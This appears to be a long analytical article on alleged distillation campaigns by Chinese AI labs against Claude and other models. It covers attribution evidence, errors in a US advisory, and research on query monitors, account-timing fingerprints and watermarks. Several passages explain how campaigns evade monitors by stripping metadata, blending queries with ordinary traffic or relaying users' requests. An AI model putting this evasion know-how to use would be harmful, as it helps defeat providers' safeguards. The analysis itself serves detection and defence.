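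Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, ran a campaign through only 273 accounts. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June in which Zhipu fed captured reasoning back to Claude to clean it up for training. Anthropic also reports that Zhipu's employees gave up on Fable, its most capable generally available model, and turned to other models "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". Anthropic presumably learned their reasons from something the employees had written, perhaps in a prompt or a file they gave to Claude.

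According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax created the service to harvest conversations, but the sign is weak because customers in China can buy Chinese models directly and have little need of a proxy for them. The shell company's ownership is much better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it established who owns the company.

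### How many accounts did a campaign need?

The average number of exchanges per account varied greatly between campaigns. These averages are approximate because Anthropic gave many of the totals as "over" or "almost" a round number.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | Undisclosed | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | Unknown |
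| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 1 day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot's relay | 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| Zhipu's reasoning clean-up | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |

Anthropic doesn't give the total number of accounts behind Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, only the 3,500 in use on the busiest day, so the average per account can't be calculated. The figure for Zhipu may be too low. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to the company in the same ten days, which would average about 11,000 per account if all of them went through the 273 accounts.

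The highest daily rate per account is about 150 times the lowest. The rates would be similar and modest if attackers had to keep each account's usage low to avoid a ban. On Alibaba's busiest day, the average account sent a request every 100 seconds around the clock. At that rate, Moonshot could have relayed its 30,000 requests a day through 35 accounts, but it used 5,380.

The most likely explanation is that many of these accounts belonged to brokers. A transfer station that distributes requests at random over 5,380 accounts will have used almost all of them after 50,000 requests, even if the provider bans none. The number of accounts in a campaign would then mostly reflect how many accounts the broker had. It is an upper limit on how many the attackers lost to bans, and the true number could be far lower.

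Moonshot's record supports this. In the campaign that Anthropic reported in February, Moonshot sent 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 per account. Its later relay averaged 56 exchanges per account. The number of accounts Moonshot needed varied greatly with how it reached Claude. Provider bans evidently had not made extensive account rotation necessary for a campaign, although they did force Alibaba to change pools.

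### Testing the joint advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's threat report. The agencies probably had some evidence of their own, which would make their confirmation more valuable. They accused StepFun, which neither of Anthropic's two reports mentions, and listed GPT, Gemini and Grok models, whose logs Anthropic cannot see.

But the agencies also relied on what companies had already published. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they cited industry disclosures about large proxy networks. They also repeated Anthropic's February account of MiniMax switching models within 24 hours. In Lin's comparison with several radars, some of this evidence is the same radar counted twice, so it doesn't independently confirm the companies' findings. SecureWorld adds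 that the agencies presented no direct evidence for their statement that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns.

Outsiders can't inspect the agencies' records, but they can check the agencies' dates against DeepSeek's releases. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts that DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

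| Model on the DeepSeek list | Public release | Out by mid-2025? | Out before R1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | Unclear |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Yes | No |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | Yes | No |
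| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | Yes | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Borderline | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

Three of the twelve models came out after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly copied them. At least nine came out after R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, so they can't have contributed to it.

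On a charitable reading, the agencies carelessly summarized a real campaign rather than inventing one. DeepSeek kept updating both models, with a new R1 in May 2025 and new versions of V3 in March, August, September and December. If "R1 and V3" includes all of these, and the campaign continued until late 2025, every model on the list could have played some part. The agencies would then have got the end date wrong by several months and described two families of models as if they were two models.

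The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. The agencies wrote that the company used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model in late 2025. MiniMax released M2 in October and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the claim can be true only of a later version of M2.

The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, one of two models whose files OpenAI released for anyone to download. LLM Stats records that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, came out on 5 August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Moonshot could have run the smaller model on its own computers, with no account, proxy or broker. At the time, *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* saw no clear use for the two models except distillation into Chinese ones. Training on answers from gpt-oss-20b, as Moonshot may well have done, would not be model extraction, since OpenAI had given the model away.

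The same list contains both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for one Google model. It also includes GPT-3, whose original versions OpenAI withdrew in January 2024, well before mid-2025, when the agencies say the campaign began. Perhaps somebody copied these names from software settings or a broker's menu, where duplicates and obsolete labels are common. The list would then come from real records, but those records would show which models Moonshot had access to, or had tried, rather than which ones it distilled.

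The dates in other entries are consistent. The agencies date StepFun's campaign to between late 2025 and early 2026, and all nine models they list for it were available by December 2025. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K2 on answers from GPT-4o, which was available more than a year before Kimi K2.

These errors weaken the advisory as independent evidence, though they don't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot is innocent. The dates are among the few details a reader can verify, and the agencies evidently didn't verify them. Anyone relying on the advisory to justify a penalty should ask for the underlying records, because a defence lawyer would certainly challenge the errors, beginning with the one about Sonnet 4.5.

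### The replies and the missing evidence

The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Fox News when it published its February story, and Alibaba had no comment on the June letter, according to The Edge Singapore.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called the Alibaba allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and hold back Chinese technology. Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too. Tian is right that Anthropic benefits commercially if its competitors are punished, which is a good reason to want to see its evidence but not a reason to think the accounts belonged to someone else.

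The Chinese government's first direct response concerned Moonshot. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Chen and Li report that by September the ministry was threatening countermeasures if Washington acted on the agencies' allegations. The argument that distillation is widespread doesn't answer the specific accusation that Moonshot used 5,380 false accounts.

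Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying American technology to build Kimi K3, and US officials said the company had used Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a specific rebuttal from Moonshot employee Randy Xian. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," Xian wrote sarcastically, noting that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

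The argument has two weaknesses. According to Uren, Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted export controls on Fable and that the company would restore customers' access, so some customers must have had access before July. Moonshot also didn't need to train the whole model on Fable's answers. Developers often add such data in the last stages of training, and two weeks could be enough for a limited round.

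Anthropic's report gives Xian better support. Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and it describes only Zhipu as targeting Fable. Its section on Moonshot mentions Opus. But the agencies wrote that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3. If Zhipu was the one Fable- or Mythos-class case, the agencies either had evidence that Anthropic lacked, perhaps from a cloud platform, or were mistaken about a central claim against Moonshot.

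The experts quoted by Shen objected that the White House had given no justification for its claim. They also pointed out that copyright doesn't protect a model's output, which matters to whether Moonshot broke the law but not to whether it sent the queries. Nathan Lambert, who runs the newsletter Interconnects AI, also spent part of a discussion after K3's release on "why so many distillation takes are bad".

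Anthropic ended its February report by saying it was publishing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The report describes the evidence but does not include it. Anthropic has released totals, techniques and conclusions, but not the metadata, the account records or the matches to particular employees.

Anthropic has some good reasons not to publish its records. The raw logs contain private information about bystanders, including hundreds of Xiaomi's users, and the metadata would show attackers which fields to clean. But Anthropic could let an independent examiner see the records in confidence and publish only the findings. The examiner could check a sample of accounts to see whether the metadata points to the named company, and how often the same test would wrongly implicate an ordinary customer. No outsider has yet checked Anthropic's claim of "high confidence"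 in this way.

### Which clues will recur?

Several of the clues that identified the companies came from mistakes. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, the metadata in Moonshot's requests matched its senior staff, and SenseTime gave Claude its training software to work on. A careful company could avoid all three mistakes by paying separately for each account, removing identifying details from its requests and using its own model for internal programming.

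Attackers seem to be learning to hide their identities. Alibaba's first pool used virtual cards and disposable addresses, which make shared payments and registrations harder to find. According to SecureWorld, the agencies also describe software that automatically removes metadata from requests before they leave the company's systems. An investigator relying on the clues from February would probably do worse against a company using that software.

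People still make new mistakes, particularly in a large organisation. A campaign may involve dozens of engineers over several months, and one of them pasting the wrong file can be enough to identify the company. As an invented example, suppose each of 30 engineers independently has a 5 per cent chance of leaving a usable clue during a campaign. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. If shared software removes identifying details from everyone's requests and cuts the individual risk to 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one clue falls to about 14 per cent. This illustrates why centralised cleaning is a bigger threat to attribution than more careful staff would be.

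Other traces are much harder to avoid because they come from the campaign's purpose. A company that wants millions of worked solutions has to request them, and the requests will concentrate on the skills it wants to copy. Spreading the requests over more accounts doesn't reduce the total. These traces mainly help with detection and linkage.

Timing can also help identify the company behind a campaign, because a laboratory needs its data before it finishes training. Anthropic noticed that most of Xiaomi's activity began just as a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending, and that Zhipu targeted cybersecurity skills ahead of the release of GLM 5.3. A company could hide such a link by collecting data months early, but the data would then come from older models. A match in timing only narrows the list of suspects, however.

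A relay leaves the most direct trace of the company that benefits. The company has to forward its users' requests while they wait for answers, so it can't delay or thoroughly rewrite the requests without making its own service worse. It can avoid this exposure if it stops relaying and replays saved conversations later, as Xiaomi did. Buying logs would leave even less of a trace, and SenseTime might have escaped notice altogether if its engineers had used another coding assistant.

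### How long did identification take, and what did it cost?

None of the accusers has published how long its investigations took, so the known dates give only upper limits. Anthropic named Alibaba to the senators 49 days after the first exchange it counted and five days after the last. If it began with no suspect, it went from detection to a name in at most seven weeks. OpenAI sent Congress the February memo about 13 months after opening its investigation of DeepSeek, though it may have reached its conclusion long before then. The agencies published their account of DeepSeek's campaign almost two years after the date they give for its start.

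The accusers haven't disclosed any costs either, whether in money, staff or computing, so these cases don't show whether one more identification costs the accuser less than one more disguise costs the attacker. But Anthropic accused three companies in February and seven in September, including the original three, which suggests that a large provider can afford to do this repeatedly. The later investigations of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were probably cheaper than the first ones, since Anthropic already knew something about their staff, methods and the networks they used.

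Anthropic says that instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time, it tries to attribute the activity to an organisation so that it can act against the whole operation. Watching a campaign for longer produces better evidence, but the attacker goes on collecting answers in the meantime, a loss that wouldn't appear in a security team's budget. At the rate of Alibaba's busiest day, one more day of observation would have given the company nearly 3 million more exchanges to train on. Anthropic doesn't say whether it ever left accounts open to gather evidence.

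## What can the queries alone reveal?

If the next campaign hides its registrations, payments and network addresses without a mistake, and its software removes every identifying detail from its requests, no payment, network or device record will link its accounts. The provider will still have the text of every query and know which account sent it and when.

Query records can sometimes show that a group of accounts is working together, but not who runs the group, unless someone types a name into a query.

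### Why monitors that judge one account at a time fail

Suppose, as an invented example, that one in ten queries from ordinary users is about mathematics, compared with one in five from a campaign collecting maths solutions. The campaign spreads 1,640 queries a week over 50 accounts, or about 33 each. An ordinary account with 33 queries would send 3.3 maths questions on average, and a campaign account would send 6.6. But about 4 per cent of such ordinary accounts would send seven or more by chance. Among 100,000 customers, flagging every account that did so would wrongly implicate more than 4,000 innocent people and still miss about half of the campaign's accounts.

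The 50 accounts together send 328 maths questions, while the provider would expect 164. That surplus is more than 13 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. But the provider doesn't know which 50 accounts to combine.

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor for detecting the extraction of decision trees, simple models that classify things through a series of splits. The monitor trains its own copy of the tree on each customer's queries and answers, then measures how much of the original the copy has captured. To detect customers working together, it pools the queries of several customers and looks for the group that has jointly learned the most. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten customers out of 100, so the monitor adds them one at a time, always taking the customer who contributes most, which requires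 only 955 trials. But this method selects customers by how good a copy they could build if they shared their answers, and they may have no connection to each other.

*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests whether customers of an image classifier are colluding by comparing them in pairs. It measures how far each submitted image lies from typical training images in the model's internal representation, then checks whether two customers' images deviate in the same way. In a simulation with 100 customers, of whom 2 to 20 colluded, the test was more than 91 per cent accurate.

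Each of those customers sent 50,000 images, about 75 times as many queries as the average account in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February. The test also classified two customers as accomplices unless it found a difference between their queries. With only a few dozen queries from each, it would often find no difference between unrelated customers and wrongly classify them as accomplices.

Detectors built for images also do badly on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* reports a trial of PRADA, a monitor that examines each customer's queries separately. PRADA flagged 49.0 per cent of attackers and 51.6 per cent of ordinary users, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart.

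### Comparing a whole window of traffic

One way around the problem is to ignore accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* proposes comparing a window of 1,500 incoming queries, from any number of customers, with a sample of past queries that the provider believes to be innocent.

Software first turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places queries with similar meanings close together. The detector then calculates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

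MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

The result is close to zero when the window and the sample contain the same mix of topics, because the terms cancel. It rises when many queries in the window resemble each other more than they resemble past traffic. To set the alarm threshold, the provider compares innocent samples with each other a thousand times and takes the value that only 5 per cent of those comparisons exceed.

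In tests on 14 combinations of attack and ordinary traffic, the detector raised false alarms on 0.3 per cent of windows containing only ordinary traffic. It caught 59 per cent of attacks when they made up a twentieth of the window, 93.7 per cent when they made up a tenth, and all of them from a quarter upwards. It needs a lot of traffic to do this. In a trial on five of the combinations, with windows of 100 queries, it caught only 1.2 per cent of attacks that made up a twentieth of the window.

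These tests were easier than real monitoring, because the innocent windows came from the same collections of text as the reference sample. A real provider has to compare this week's customers with last month's, and their interests change. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the MMD test on successive weeks of real conversations with a threshold meant to give a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The actual rate was 11.6 per cent, and the test caught a plain maths campaign in 60 per cent of weeks.

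Even when an alarm is correct, the provider learns only that something is wrong somewhere in the window and still has to find the accounts responsible.

### Looking for accounts that move together

Khilar, an independent researcher, tried to find those accounts from their queries alone. He used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each scrambled IP address as an account. He designed the monitor using about a million messages from 98,331 addresses, dated April 2023 to April 2024.

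Khilar then replaced 50 ordinary accounts in each test week with a simulated campaign. The campaign's 50 accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week in total, and each sent roughly as many as a typical user. In the main test, they sent maths problems from a generated dataset of the kind developers use for training.

The monitor works in five steps:

1. It embeds every query and summarises each account's queries as a fingerprint of its topics.
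2. It subtracts what was normal over the previous four weeks, which leaves each account's deviation from ordinary use.
3. It picks out the group of accounts whose deviations most strongly point the same way.
4. It scores the group. A high score means that the group concentrates on one broad topic without sending many near-identical queries.
5. It raises the alarm if the score is higher than almost all the scores from earlier weeks.

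In the first version, the third step let one unusual user outweigh a whole campaign. Suppose two campaign accounts deviate from normal by (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.2), where the first number is extra maths and the second is extra chemistry, and a student with chemistry homework deviates by (0, 6). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 3 between the two campaign accounts. The student's similarity with herself is 36, so she dominates the calculation even though nobody is working with her.

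Khilar's remedy, called hollowing, deletes each account's similarity with itself and scales every deviation to the same length. The two campaign accounts then have a similarity of 0.99, while the student's similarity to either is at most 0.13. Hollowing can also find accounts that mix their maths with ordinary queries, because mixing shrinks the deviation without changing its direction.

The fifth step needs realistic examples of innocent weeks. When Khilar set a threshold once, using early weeks, it gave false alarms on 12 per cent of later weeks instead of the intended 1 per cent. Shuffling accounts or queries to create artificial innocent weeks also failed, because it broke up groups of innocent users who ask similar things. Thresholds worked when Khilar set them using whole past weeks, each compared with the month before it.

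### The test on seventeen untouched weeks

Khilar had made many of the design choices after seeing results on the same 24 test weeks, which would make the monitor look better than it was. To correct for this, Khilar froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024.

The test covered three versions of the monitor. One selects accounts by raw similarity, one by direction alone, and one scores up to 20 candidate groups and keeps the highest score.

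| Group inserted into the week | Raw similarity | Direction alone | Several groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plain maths campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Campaign mixed with ordinary queries | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign closest to ordinary use | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Innocent maths evaluation, 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Innocent maths evaluation, 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

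A plain campaign is therefore quite easy to detect. Detectors that judged accounts separately caught at most 1 per cent of the same campaigns in data from the earlier weeks. The false-alarm rate of nearly 2 per cent is twice what Khilar intended, but it is a rough estimate because it is based on only 17 weeks.

The bottom two rows show a serious problem for enforcement. Companies test models by running a standard set of questions through them, and a team may well use several accounts. When ten accounts ran a standard set of school maths problems, every version gave the same result as it did for the campaign. Evaluations covering many subjects caused far fewer alarms in the earlier weeks, between 2 and 7 per cent.

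The monitor can't distinguish the two because it detects a coordinated change of topic, whatever the reason. It caught maths questions written by people in 94 per cent of the earlier weeks and generated ones in 79 per cent, although Khilar had expected it to respond to something peculiar to generated training data. It also caught 94 per cent of campaigns that put a fixed template around each problem, much as Alibaba's software allegedly did.

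The test was also easier than real monitoring because its weekly populations were small, with the 50 campaign accounts making up 14 to 50 per cent of them. Among 100,000 customers, 50 accounts would be 0.05 per cent. Khilar found no version that caught campaigns reliably with few false alarms when the campaign held 2.5 per cent of accounts or less. Even if all 24,000 accounts from Anthropic's February report had been active at once, they would have been below that share at any provider with more than 960,000 active accounts.

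In a larger population of 10,000, the campaign's 50 accounts still scored above the alarm threshold in every trial when Khilar told the software which accounts they were. When the software had to find the group without this information, the first version never picked the right one, because other groups stood out more. Scoring several groups solved this, but only with an idealised threshold that Khilar set using the same weeks being tested. The best threshold a provider could have used in practice gave 5 per cent false alarms. At the rate Khilar measured for whole weeks, this version would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week in a population of 100,000.

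Processing one week of queries from a few hundred accounts took about 0.2 seconds on a single graphics processor, so most of the cost of one more identification would come from having people investigate those 160 accounts.

### The benign-coordination barrier

Ordinary customers often send similar queries without meaning to coordinate. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's software may send the same template from several accounts. A monitor that looks for coordinated groups will find some of these innocent groups every week. It can catch a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive of them.

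Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier and defines it as a score. If the provider accepts false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks, the barrier is the score that the most distinctive innocent group exceeds in only 1 per cent of weeks. A provider can measure it without having seen a campaign. If the barrier is 2.8, the provider catches a campaign that scores 3.0. If a few large customers then start running weekly evaluations that score 3.5, the barrier rises above 3.0 and the provider would miss the same campaign.

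Such changes do happen. In a single public log, Khilar measured how strongly innocent accounts moved together, relative to chance. The ratio rose from 1.14 in the earlier weeks to 2.22 in the later ones.

The barrier limits how often any detector can catch the campaign. Let α be the false-alarm rate the provider accepts, and let π be the probability that an innocent group whose queries look exactly like the campaign's turns up in a given week. The chance of catching the campaign in any one week is then at most α/π.

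A week with the campaign looks the same as a week with the innocent lookalikes, so the detector must raise the alarm equally often in both. Suppose the provider accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and lookalikes appear in 10 per cent of weeks without a campaign. In 1,000 such weeks, the detector can raise ten false alarms, and 100 weeks contain lookalikes. Even if all ten alarms fall in those 100 weeks, the detector flags only 10 per cent of them, so it can catch the campaign at most 10 per cent of the time. To catch it in nine weeks out of ten, the provider would have to accept false alarms in 9 per cent of weeks, or almost five weeks a year.

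Watching for longer can help. If lookalikes appear independently in one week out of ten, they will appear two weeks running only one time in a hundred, whereas a continuing campaign appears every week. In this ideal case, the provider could reach its 1 per cent false-alarm rate after two weeks. But waiting won't distinguish a campaign from a customer who runs the same evaluation every week.

Most campaigns will differ at least slightly from innocent traffic, so the provider can add up weak evidence from week to week. The average evidence per week is the relative entropy, *D*, between the distributions of scores with and without a campaign. At a false-alarm rate of α, the best possible test needs about ln(1/α)/*D* weeks on average to detect a campaign.

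With α at 1 per cent, ln(1/α) is about 4.6. If *D* is 0.5, a typical week multiplies the odds in favour of a campaign by about 1.65, and reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes 4.6/0.5, or roughly nine weeks. If the attacker blends in better and halves *D*, it takes more than 18 weeks. The campaign in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba lasted 45 days, so a nine-week investigation would have outlasted it.

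This formula assumes that the weeks are independent, that the campaign continues throughout, and that the provider knows what both kinds of week should look like. A real provider has to learn what to expect from its records. In Khilar's practical version of the test, the short history limited how much evidence any one week could contribute, and even an obvious campaign took about three weeks to confirm.

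The records may already contain a campaign. When Khilar's campaign had been growing during the eight weeks before the test, the direction-only version caught it 32 per cent of the time instead of 98, because the thresholds had risen with it. The window test is just as vulnerable. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* reports that putting attack queries into 5 per cent of the supposedly innocent sample raised false alarms to 62.7 per cent. The detector also missed almost all windows with a 5 per cent attack share, because these now looked normal.

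Both papers recommend keeping a trusted older sample for comparison, which may be difficult for the largest providers. If the US agencies are right that DeepSeek's campaign began in late 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to go back a long way to find weeks they could trust, and their customers now use the models quite differently.

### Why relays may be invisible

A relay, such as the one Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, passes on requests from people who actually want help with their homework, code or emails. If the requests in each account look exactly like ordinary customers' requests, innocent lookalikes are present every week, so π is 1 and the detector can't catch the relay more often than it raises false alarms.

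Better query analysis would not change this, because the queries would contain nothing to find. The same is true of old conversations that a laboratory buys from a transfer station.

The argument holds only if the traffic matches perfectly, and a real relay's might not. One account could carry several strangers' unfinished conversations at once, which would look odd for a single customer. A relay that forwards only the most valuable requests, as DeepSeek allegedly did with some coding requests, would also send an unusually high share of them. Khilar did not simulate a relay, and calls doing so the most important experiment still to be done.

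### What a campaign gives up by blending in

An attacker without users of its own has to find questions that are useful for training and also look like what ordinary people ask. To measure how much this requirement hurts training, Khilar trained a small model for each simulated campaign on the questions and answers it would have collected, then tested the model on 400 school maths problems.

The model initially got 3.5 per cent of the answers right. After 3,000 queries from the plain campaign, its score had risen by 10.4 percentage points. The most successful campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points, or 42 per cent as much. That campaign had only about 150 effectively different questions, because few useful questions could pass as an ordinary user's.

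This is encouraging for providers, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one benchmark and one model with 360 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Khilar trained each version only twice, with different random starting points, and took the answers from existing datasets instead of a live teacher. The hidden campaigns gained 4 to 18 extra problems out of 400.

The result also depends on how capable the student model already is. A slightly larger model that was already fairly good at maths gained 9.8 points from 100 questions and no more from 900. It seems to have learned mainly how to present its answers, and disguising the questions did not measurably reduce its gain. The accused companies all had capable models of their own, so the same may be true of them in some subjects. But they probably would not have sent millions of queries, as Anthropic alleges they did, if a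 few hundred had been enough.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* found a similar trade-off on a simpler task, judging whether film reviews were positive. When attackers made up a twentieth of the traffic, choosing queries to avoid detection reduced the detection rate from 84 to 70 per cent. It also reduced the accuracy of their copy from 76 to 67 per cent. When they made up a tenth of the traffic, the detector still caught them every time.

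Catching a plain campaign quickly does not prevent all the damage. In Khilar's test, the alarm usually came at the end of the first week, after 1,640 queries. By then the small model had gained 8.8 points, most of what it would have gained from 3,000 queries.

### From a few known accounts to the rest

When the first version of Khilar's monitor raised a correct alarm, at least 94 per cent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. But it flagged only 12 to 31 per cent of the campaign's accounts, and it did not identify who ran any of them. An investigator would know that a dozen accounts were probably working together, but would still be at the second step of the route from a query to a defendant.

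Queries become much more useful once the provider knows some of the campaign's accounts from another source. Khilar gave the software 15 of a campaign's 50 accounts and asked for the 50 accounts whose deviations were most similar to theirs. This recovered 96 to 100 per cent of the whole campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 where searching without any known accounts had failed.

The conditions were ideal, because the thresholds came from the test data and the software was given the number of accounts in the campaign. If all 50 accounts it returned were new, at least 15 were innocent, since only 35 were left to find, and a provider that banned the whole list would have banned those innocent accounts too.

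In the Kestrel example, the provider missed twenty of the transfer station's accounts because they were paid for differently. If those twenty were used for the same programming tasks as the others, the provider might now identify them from their queries. An engineer's username, carelessly left in a handful of queries, could likewise lead the provider from one account to most of the campaign.

The username connects Kestrel to the account where it appeared. The connection is weaker for the accounts found through similar queries, which show only that those accounts were doing similar work. Large collections of maths and coding problems are public, so two laboratories that used the same one could look like a single campaign.

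Query times offer another way to extend a list. A November follow-up, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), used only the times when each request arrived and its answer finished. A campaign usually runs a limited number of programs, called workers, and each waits for an answer before sending its next query. If eight workers share 40 accounts, at most eight accounts are busy at once, and when one stops, another soon starts.

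The ratio *R* measures this turn-taking by dividing the variance of the total number of requests in progress by the sum of the variances for each account. For unrelated customers, *R* is close to 1. For workers that are busy a fraction *p* of the time and choose at random among *M* accounts, it is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/*M*). With eight workers that are busy 80 per cent of the time across 40 accounts, *R* is 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2, so the variance of the total is about a fifth of what it would be for 40 unrelated customers.

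Khilar planted simulated campaigns in three hours of real traffic from a public service that runs AI models, and gave the software a fifth of each campaign's accounts. For several common ways of sharing accounts, the software needed at most 20 minutes of traffic to rank the remaining accounts. It ranked a randomly chosen campaign account above a randomly chosen unrelated one 94 to 100 per cent of the time.

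Such a ranking still contains mistakes. In an earlier trial on a test server, a 40-account campaign scored 97 per cent on this measure, but about 11 of the top 40 accounts in a similar ranking belonged to somebody else. The method did much worse on other ways of sharing accounts, some of which leave no trace in the timing.

The known accounts could come from the providers' own classifiers, which look for suspicious questions. According to Khilar, these classifiers already ban tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours, and wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent. They detect only accounts whose questions look suspicious, but the timing of those questions could then help find other accounts run by the same software. This would have to happen before the known accounts were banned.

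A provider can also test a suspected link by slowing down the suspected accounts during randomly chosen periods and checking whether their work moves to other accounts. In simulations in Khilar's October paper, this test caught every campaign that moved its work to accounts the provider had not yet flagged. But an innocent team that shared its work in the same way also set off the test in 82 to 98 per cent of runs, and a full test took twelve weeks.

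Honest companies use multiple accounts for many of the same reasons as attackers. In Khilar's timing tests, a simulated company that spread its work over ten accounts was as easy to detect as any campaign. If such companies outnumber campaigns by ten to one, then in a search that doesn't start from a suspect account, ten of every eleven groups found will be honest companies, even if the accounts in each group really do belong together.

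In one hour of the public service's records, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, nearly all to the same model. If the requests had been distributed at random, the accounts' totals would typically have differed from the average by about 14. The even totals, together with the timing, leave little doubt that one program was assigning requests to all 46 accounts in turn. But Khilar could not tell who was running the program or whether they were doing anything wrong.

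## Can a copied model show where it came from?

Whoever runs those 46 accounts can stay anonymous indefinitely, but a company that trains a model on the answers usually releases it under its own name because it wants people to use it. An investigator can therefore start with a known company and test whether its model learned from a particular provider's answers.

Rotating accounts or using false names and proxies doesn't remove this kind of evidence. If Kestrel, the invented developer, collects solutions to two million programming tasks through 400 accounts, the solutions end up in one training set, just as they would if Kestrel had used a single account in its own name.

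Outsiders could also repeat the test. Fedasiuk (2026) points out in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the evidence for attribution has so far come from the accusers' own forensics. The accusers' logs are private, but anyone can question a public model. Several of the accused companies also release their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds.

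### A watermark in the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time, and often several tokens would fit. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The choice normally depends on a random number, but with a watermark it depends on a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers notice nothing, because the same key favours "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next, but someone with the key can check how often a text's word choices match the ones it favours.

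A model trained on marked text picks up some of these preferences. Suppose a suspect model's answers contain 1,000 choices between two equally good words. An unrelated model would match the key about 500 times. If the suspect matches it 560 times, the probability of matching that often by chance is less than one in 10,000.

Counting matches works only where the suspect repeats the short runs of words that the key depends on. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test at Meta that avoids this limitation:

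1. The investigator asks the suspect model 1,900 questions on one subject and keeps the start of each answer, about a million tokens in all.
2. Software calculates how training on those answers would change the weights of a small, unrelated model. It does the same for answers that the provider's model writes with its real key, and with each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
3. The software subtracts the changes that unmarked models' answers also produce, then ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining changes match the suspect's.

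If the suspect never learned from the marked text, the real key is no different from the decoys and will come first only one time in 1,000. The probability of a result at least this good by luck is

*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000

so if four decoys beat the real key, *p* is 0.005. This holds only if the provider chose its key before examining the suspect. A dishonest provider could otherwise try 1,000 keys and claim to have been using whichever came first. It could rule out that suspicion by lodging the key with an outsider before putting it into service.

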